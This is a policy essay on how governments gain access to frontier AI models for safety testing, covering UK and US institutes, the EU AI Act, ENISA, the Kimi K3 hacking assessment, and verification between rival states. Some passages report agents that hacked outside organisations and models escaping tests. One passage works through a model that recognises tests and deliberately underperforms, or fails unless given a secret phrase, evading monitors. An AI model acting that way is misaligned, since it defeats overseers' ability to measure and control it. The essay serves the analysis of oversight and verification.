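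The result on token limits did not hold for stronger models, which did much better when the UK institute raised the same limit a year later. The network had warned that this might happen. Testers who practise on older public models may still learn settings that make a new model look less capable than it is.

The hacking tests needed no developer's permission because the models were open. The fraud and leak tests included closed models, but their names are withheld from the published account, which does not mention early access. The exercise is therefore evidence that governments can share methods, translations and work, but not that they can share a model before its release.

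The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, improving elicitation and keeping records. Canada's institute separately published an argument for openness about methods, except for jailbreaks and test questions about weapons and hacking. Common methods would help a new institute start testing quickly, but it would first need access to a model.

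### ENISA's long wait for Mythos 5

The European Union tried to negotiate access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The negotiations involved ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which is separate from the AI Office. ENISA wanted to know what the models could do to European networks and how defenders might use them.

In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 30 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to get ENISA access to the model. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. At the end of the month, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

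The two sides then spent months negotiating what access would mean, and in June the American export ban shut out all foreign users for 18 days. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had the model (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). By then Mythos 5 had been out for three months and Anthropic had released its successor, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive.

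Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use the model only for defensive purposes. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration the agency received, so it is unclear whether ENISA can switch off any safeguards. By contrast, the UK institute tested Mythos 5 before release and could read its full reasoning.

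OpenAI moved faster than Anthropic. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model and began contacting EU member states while Anthropic was still under pressure over Mythos. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the discussions for OpenAI, presented the offer as help in defending public institutions and infrastructure. ENISA later received GPT-5.6-Cyber, and it had GPT-6 Astra within about a week after that model's release on 3 September.

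ENISA's access is a doubtful example of the EU's AI law at work, although The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* described it as one of the first clear ones. The Commission credited "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic, and ENISA joined a programme that the company runs and can presumably end. The law may have helped indirectly, since Anthropic agreed to share the model in June knowing that the Commission's powers would begin in August. The Commission has not disclosed whether this affected the outcome.

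The European Commission is preparing guidance with ENISA on access to advanced models for cybersecurity. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*, the guidance is to include contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. The Commission is also exploring whether member states could buy access jointly, which would give them the rights of a large customer.

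### What the EU can demand by law

The EU AI Act gives the Commission a legal right to examine a developer's model, which the UK institute lacks. The Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based, and developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Most duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

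The Commission can first demand documents. It can then evaluate the model itself if the documents don't show whether the developer has obeyed the law, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk at EU level. The provision, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, allows the Commission to request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. The request must state its purpose, its legal basis, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

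A second regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allows this access to extend to the model's weights, the computers that host it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the test. On paper, this is far deeper access than OpenAI or Anthropic is publicly known to have given the UK institute.

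When the Commission tests a model on a developer's servers, the regulation also lets it require the developer to switch off any logging that would track its access, as far as needed to keep the test questions private. It would still be hard for the Commission to check that the developer had done so unless it also inspected the servers or ran the weights itself.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, 2026). Christoph calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that the maximum fine for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. Blocking an evaluation is an offence even if the model turns out to be harmless.

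It is much less clear whether the Commission can use these powers before a model's release. According to the European Commission, a developer must report a model during development if it knows the model will be among the most advanced. The developer must also assess serious risks throughout the model's life, including during development. But the right of access applies to a "general-purpose AI model", and the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that a model still in testing is excluded.

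The Commission could answer that a finished model awaiting its launch date is no longer a prototype, particularly if the company's staff already use it for ordinary work. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives several arguments for applying the law to such internal use, including that the Act covers a developer that supplies a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo treats the question as open, and considers that research and testing before internal use arguably fall outside the Act. The own-use argument would also be weaker for a model used only by staff in San Francisco, where most leading American models are likely to be used first.

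The Commission can order interim measures, including a ban on putting a model on the EU market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it has preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law. A developer that expected such a ban might prefer to let the Commission test the model before launch, which would give the EU some leverage even if its right of access began only on launch day.

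The Commission has started cautiously. Early in September it sent some unnamed developers requests for information about the security of their models, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). It asked what access they gave outside evaluators and how they responded to the evaluators' recommendations, information that the British public mostly can't get. In October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that it was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The answer may help settle how far the Act applies before a model's release. None of these reported steps was a compulsory test of a model.

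Staffing is another constraint. The AI Office began enforcement with 36 people, according to The Next Web, while the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The European Commission (2026) plans to fund new evaluation capacity but does not expect it to be working until 2027. For now, the EU has stronger rights than Britain but is probably less able to use them at short notice.

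A compulsory test could also bring the EU into conflict with the United States. American export law applies most naturally to a model's weights, so if the Commission demanded a copy of them, the US government could require the developer to get a licence before sending it. The developer might then have to break either EU or US law. The dispute could also do serious political damage. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, as The Next Web reported. The Commission could reduce the legal risk by testing through the developer's servers, but the June ban on foreign users showed that the US government can block that too.

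### Kimi K3 and other Chinese models

Governments can test open-weight models without anyone's agreement, and most of the leading ones are Chinese. In July 2026 the US institute worked with the UK institute to test Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) published the joint assessment on 23 July, so the institutes tested the model at an unusual time, after its public release but before the planned release of its weights. They must have accessed it through a hosted service or some other arrangement. The assessment mentions only that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited which tests they ran. If the requests went through Moonshot's servers, the testers had good reason to withhold their more sensitive questions.

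The institutes first tested whether Kimi K3 could turn known software flaws into working attacks. They used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its choice on the target.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open-weight) | Most capable US models |
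|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, flaws used to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is too large to be chance. Kimi K3 fully exploited none of the 41 flaws, and a model able to fully exploit 7% of such flaws would do that badly only about one time in 20. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is less certain, since eight points is a small difference on 41 tasks, but it also got further than GLM-5.2 in The Last Ones, the UK institute's simulated company network.

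Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on that network in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to give a useful success rate, and the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The one success shows that the model can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once it is inside.

The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. They had less need to do this with Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The scores therefore understate how useful Kimi K3 would be to an attacker compared with the American models on sale, which were more capable but had working filters. Once the weights are public, users can also train away any remaining refusals, and Moonshot can't stop them by closing their accounts.

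The assessment includes no response from Moonshot and does not mention any agreement with the company. It describes its results as preliminary. The US institute uses an overall score for hacking ability to compare American and Chinese models over time. Kimi K3's score is based only on ExploitBench, while other models' scores are based on more kinds of task. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence. Nothing suggests that the test affected that decision.

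The UK institute had also compared open and closed models on its own. In July it reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

These figures give Britain another reason to want early access to American models. If the gap stays the same, testers of a new closed model can also predict what anyone will be able to do about half a year later with a downloadable model that lacks effective safeguards. Defenders can use that time to repair their systems. Testing the open model gives far less warning, because by then attackers have it too and its developer can't recall it.

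### The routes compared

| Route | Whose consent is needed | Can testing precede release? | Depth of access | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between institutes | Both governments; also the developer, for an unreleased model | Not under the agreement alone | Methods, staff and findings; joint tests of available models | Either government |
| Direct arrangement with the developer | The developer's; in practice sometimes the US government's | Yes for the UK institute; ENISA's access came after release | From defensive use to helpful-only versions and full reasoning | The developer, or the US government by request or order |
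| EU AI Act | Nobody's, but a developer that refuses risks a fine | Legally unclear | On paper, up to the weights and everything employees can reach | The Commission; US export controls could also block access |
| Testing a public model | Nobody's once the weights are public; before that, the host must provide service | No | Full control of the weights, or ordinary queries to a hosted model | Nobody once testers have the weights; the host, for a hosted model |

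## Whether testing among allies can lead to wider agreements between states

British and American testers have examined the same companies' unreleased models since 2024 and have often compared what they found. The two institutes measure what a model can do, usually with the help of the company that made it. A state that had signed an agreement to limit AI would want to know whether the other side was breaking it, even if that side was trying to hide it. The institutes' work therefore does not show that states in general could check one another's AI development in the same way.

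### What it takes to check another state

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) treat verification as detecting cheating early enough to stop the cheater gaining a real advantage, and they assume an opponent who is actively hiding a training run or a data centre. Of the ten methods they describe, a country can use five without the suspect's permission: satellite and thermal images, energy monitoring, customs records, financial records and tip-offs from insiders. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two would need chips that report where they are or what they are doing. None of the ten directly tests a finished model, although inspectors at a developer's offices could check whether it had tested its models properly.

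A wider agreement would need a rule precise enough for both sides to agree on whether a given model breaks it, and a right of access that continues during disputes. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 inspections a year, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice when a member suspects cheating. Inspectors would also need a way to find undeclared models, because a state is unlikely to declare a model that breaks the agreement.

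Both governments have to trust the tester, and each has to give access to its own models if it wants access to the other's. They should also agree in advance on what happens when a model fails. Wasil and colleagues leave enforcement to later work, but they suggest that a small case of chip smuggling deserves a milder response than an illegal training run.

| Requirement | British and American practice |
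|---|---|
| A stated rule | No published limit that a model must stay under |
| A right of access | None for Britain; voluntary agreements for the US institute |
| Coverage of undeclared models | None; for closed models, the institutes see what developers offer |
| A tester both sides trust | Mostly, between these two governments |
| Reciprocity | Very little, since Britain has few frontier models to offer |
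| A consequence for failure | None agreed in advance |

This practice comes close to meeting only one requirement, trust, and the two countries were close allies long before they had AI institutes. The missing rule would be the easiest gap to fill, but the US government is keeping even its criteria for reviewing new models private, according to *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. Private criteria may be enough for an American official deciding whether to worry about a model, but another state could not use them to check whether the United States was keeping a promise.

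Reciprocal testing between rivals might be more stable than the arrangement between the allies, because both rivals would lose something if either stopped. When the White House asked developers to hold models back from Britain, it did not risk losing access to British models.

### What allied testing could contribute

A wider agreement would need common tools, and the UK institute has already built some. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the UK institute's open-source software for running tests. A suspicious government could read the code before accepting a result. Governments would also have to agree on the settings, because changing them can greatly change a model's score on the same tasks, as happened with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

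The institutes have also shown that outsiders can learn a great deal about a model without holding its weights. This may be their most useful lesson for rival states, since neither side would give the other a copy of its best model. But testers who work this way have to trust whoever runs the server. British staff can reasonably assume that Anthropic has connected them to the model it promised, but a rival's testers could not assume this and would want something like the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts on nuclear material. Each seal has its own identifier and shows whether anyone has tampered with it.

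The institutes also employ staff who can build a cyber range, detect when a model cheats on a test, and argue over results with the engineers who built the model. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. However, these staff have mostly worked with companies that wanted the test to succeed. Detecting a government's lies takes different skills, closer to those of an auditor or a weapons inspector.

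The two governments also accept some of each other's findings. In September 2025 NIST credited security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic to American work "completed in partnership with" the UK institute, and in July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. Neither result required a government to give anything up. In June 2026, when more was at stake, the US government blocked Fable 5 based on its own evaluation, even though British testers had helped check the model's safeguards.

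The history of arms control gives some support to developing methods before seeking wider agreements. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data. From 2007, two allies, Britain and Norway, studied and rehearsed how inspectors could confirm that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning its design. No treaty has yet used that work, so even good preparation can go unused for a long time without a political agreement.

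### Friends, volunteers and models nobody offers

The comparison is limited because the testers are allies. A procedure that works between allies may fail against someone who falsifies the logs or connects the testers to a weaker model. Adversarial exercises could partly fix this problem. Wasil and colleagues recommend having one team plan how to hide a training run while another works out how to detect it. Britain and the United States could run a similar exercise with a real model, and would probably learn more than from another joint benchmark.

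The companies also volunteered, which let them negotiate the terms. OpenAI could stop sharing models with the UK institute tomorrow without breaking a British law. Joining a treaty is voluntary too, but a state that has signed one must provide access until it leaves.

The objection that the institutes see only what a developer offers is much harder to answer. Britain knew about Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic announced it. The institute would have no comparable way of learning about a model that a company or an army kept secret. Supporters of testing can reply that the institute would not have to find such models alone, since satellites, customs records and informants can help to find hidden data centres. That is a good reply, but it leaves the most important part of verification to intelligence agencies and inspectors, who have gained no practice at it from allied testing.

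A test of a finished model also reveals little about how much computing power the developer used to train it, or whether a stronger version is still in training. This may not matter if an agreement limits only what deployed models can do. If the agreement limits training, inspectors would need to review code and training records and interview staff, which is much more access than OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have given the UK institute.

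The interruption of September 2026 is the biggest problem for the view that allied testing can be a model for the world, because a White House request to developers was enough to cause it. Formal treaties can also break down. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and no clause in the treaty could prevent that. But Russia announced its decision, so the United States knew what had changed and could respond in kind. The White House's request became public through anonymous officials.

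### Two rivals and a limit on hacking ability

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree not to deploy any model that can complete a simulated network attack in at least half its attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. They design the simulated network together so that neither has to reveal real software flaws it knows about. B's testers then examine A's declared model with its safeguards off, as the UK institute has done with American models.

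| What B wants to know | What a British-style test would show | What else B would need |
|---|---|---|
| Can the declared model beat the limit? | A good estimate, if the model tries | Enough attempts |
| Is the model underperforming? | Some warning signs | The weights, or the right to train the model further |
| Is A using the same model it submitted? | Nothing | Checks on the computers where A runs it |
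| Does A have a hidden model? | Nothing | Intelligence, informants and inspections of data centres |

Measuring an honest model is fairly easy. If it succeeds in three of ten attempts, it appears to be under the limit, but a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would do that badly about 17% of the time. If it succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts, also 30%, the chance of such a mistake falls below 1%. Forty attempts would cost under $7,000 at $168 each, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on the UK institute's hardest range.

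The wording of the rule could cause more trouble than the statistics, because State A could submit a model that stays under the limit when tested with 100 million tokens and then let its own hackers use a billion. The two states would therefore have to test at several token allowances and agree on which one the limit applies to.

More attempts would not help against a model that hides its ability. Suppose A's model would really succeed 90% of the time, but it recognises the test in 80% of attempts and then fails on purpose. It tries properly in only 20% of attempts, so its measured success rate is:

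0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

The model passes easily at 18%. After 1,000 attempts, B's testers would be extremely confident in a figure that is wrong by a factor of five.

British testers already worry that a model might deliberately underperform on tests without anyone intending it. B would also have to worry that A had arranged it, for example by training the model to fail unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. B might catch a clumsy attempt by reading the model's reasoning, but a careful one could well succeed, since OpenAI's monitors have missed deliberate underperformance before. B's best chance of detecting it would be to train the model further on successful attacks and see whether its score jumped. A would have to allow that training and run it honestly, or hand over the weights.

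If A hides a model, B's testers never get to examine it. Training one would probably take a large data centre, which uses a lot of power and gives off heat. Wasil and colleagues describe ways to conceal this, such as building underground, pumping the heat into a lake or putting the data centre inside a power station. A could also train the forbidden model in a data centre it had declared. Inspectors might detect that from activity logs on the chips, but the chips already in use lack the necessary features.

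Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but they remain hopeful because greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. They are probably right about the engineering, but states may not agree to that access. It would let a rival's inspectors into a country's most valuable computing sites, and the United States recently hesitated even to let an ally send queries to a server.

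Hidden use of a model is even harder to detect. Once a model exists, an attack with it may need only about $50 of computing, which satellites would not detect. Wasil and colleagues concentrate on training and data centres and leave unauthorised deployment to future research. A limit on training would therefore be easier to police than a limit on deployment, but it would match the danger less closely, since two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ a lot in hacking ability.

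The usual comparison with nuclear inspection does not hold here. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from an IAEA framework and notes that the agency commonly responds to some ambiguous findings by counting a facility's nuclear material again. This is slow and expensive, but it makes sense because any material that has left the building will be missing from the count. Someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so a similar count would not reveal the copy.

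A state might hold a forbidden model that it did not train. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK institute, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If B stole A's best model before A added safeguards, inspections of B's training runs would not reveal the theft.

Testing a model carries a danger that counting warheads does not, because B's testers could use a powerful hacking tool for as long as the test lasted. A would therefore want the test run on an isolated network with A's staff watching, and B would object that those staff could learn B's methods. American companies give British testers this kind of access because they do not expect Britain to use the model against them.

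Two rival states could use British-style testing to check whether a declared model breaks a well-written rule, as long as the model does not behave deceptively during the tests and the state that declared it has given the testers access to the right model. This would still be useful, because states often want to show that they are keeping a promise, and a trusted measurement would let them do so. It would be much less useful against a state that had decided to cheat.

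### The Manchester Compact and the White House accord

Britain plans to seek an international agreement on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

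The compact's guardrail on independent experts comes closest to a system of testing. It does not specify whether the experts would work for a government, could come from another country or would see a model before release. A G20 member could let a local auditor read a developer's documents and reasonably argue that it had complied. The compact therefore proposes independent checks on developers, which is much weaker than giving states a right to check each other.

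Burnham has promised that the UK institute will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, and he has offered its expertise to other countries. If those standards specify particular tests, fixed settings and a score that counts as too dangerous, they could provide the stated rule that British and American testing has lacked.

The institute's leaders wrote to Burnham on 29 November that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The institute also sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). A compact can commit governments to keeping humans in control, but inspectors could not yet verify that a country had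 done so.

Britain has also put the international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is defensible because most of the companies that matter are abroad, but it weakens Britain's negotiating position. Burnham will be asking other countries to guarantee independent checks while his own government cannot require even London-based Google DeepMind to submit a model for testing.

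The American alternative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is already in place. President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors should oversee the whole process.

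The accord creates no new legal duty, though according to its text, governments might eventually write the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

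The accord's one advantage over pre-deployment testing as a basis for agreement between states is that it covers training as well as finished models. An external auditor who followed a model through its development could answer questions that the UK institute cannot, such as whether the developer had trained a stronger version. But the auditor would be checking the developer's controls for the developer's own board. A foreign government would have little reason to rely on the result unless it could choose the auditor or see the evidence. The signatories are also all American, so the accord does not cover Chinese models.

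The two plans are compatible. Britain could treat the accord's audits as one way to meet its guardrail on independent checks, which would make it easier for Washington to sign the compact. But the compact would then require only what the American companies had already promised.

### Could Britain be the honest broker?

In September Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker for a global deal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Two days later, Politico revealed the White House's request about British testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute is uniquely placed to be an honest broker on technical questions because it has exceptional staff and is not a product of either AI superpower. They want it to take on a large research programme, perhaps on verification, with ARIA, the British agency that funds ambitious research.

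The technical part of this argument is persuasive. Research on how to seal a server, or how to confirm that a model is the one its owner declared, requires skilled people and a realistic test site more than the newest American model. Washington could not stop such work simply by asking a company to cut off access to its models. Britain also has less to lose than the United States or China from a method that works, because it has fewer frontier models to expose.

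The political part is weaker, because China has good reasons to doubt that Britain is neutral. The UK institute depends on American companies for most of the closed models it tests, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency. In July the institute joined its US counterpart in assessing a Chinese model. If British testers declared that an American model was within an agreed limit, China could fairly ask what would happen to the testers' access if they found otherwise.

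Britain might do better to supply the methods and leave the judging to a team that includes testers from China and from countries close to neither side. A broker can be useful without being neutral, as long as both sides can check its work. They could do that with open software and a jointly built test range, but not with a confidential British report.

### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

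An agreement between the United States and China would matter most, and their talks have recently touched on testing. Before a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen. The two governments began with a narrower aim. Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) that they planned a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups.

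The United States and China do not need to trust each other very much to want that, but giving each other access to models would take more trust. The month before the Trump-Xi summit, Anthropic refused to let Beijing use its restricted new model, according to Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting*, which cited the New York Times. The two countries also lacked shared definitions. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) quoted a prediction that a first meeting would settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

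In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that both governments confirmed the agreement, although the Chinese statement gave few details. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to report. The channel could calm a crisis, but it relies on each government to report its own accidents.

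The clearest mention of testing came on 10 November, when the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement in principle on AI safety. Afterwards, Bessent stressed their agreement that humans should take part in any major military decision that uses AI. His remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) do not mention testing. The exchange may still happen, and the leaders expect to meet again at the Miami summit in December.

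Some analysts think the US and China should go no further than exchanging methods. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for modest technical talks on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, with no discussion of access to American models. They warn against attempting something like arms control. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly describes any talks as vulnerable to disputes over access and verification. China's ambassador in Washington has sounded more ambitious, urging both countries to "check brakes before setting off" (AI Safety in China, *China, US launch AI dialogue*).

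The modest approach is sensible for now, because the US government recently made an ally wait for access to new models and is very unlikely to offer them to China, its main rival. Exchanging testing methods could still make a later agreement easier. American and Chinese testers could each run the same agreed cyber test on an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 or its successor, and compare scores to see whether they get the same result. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model.
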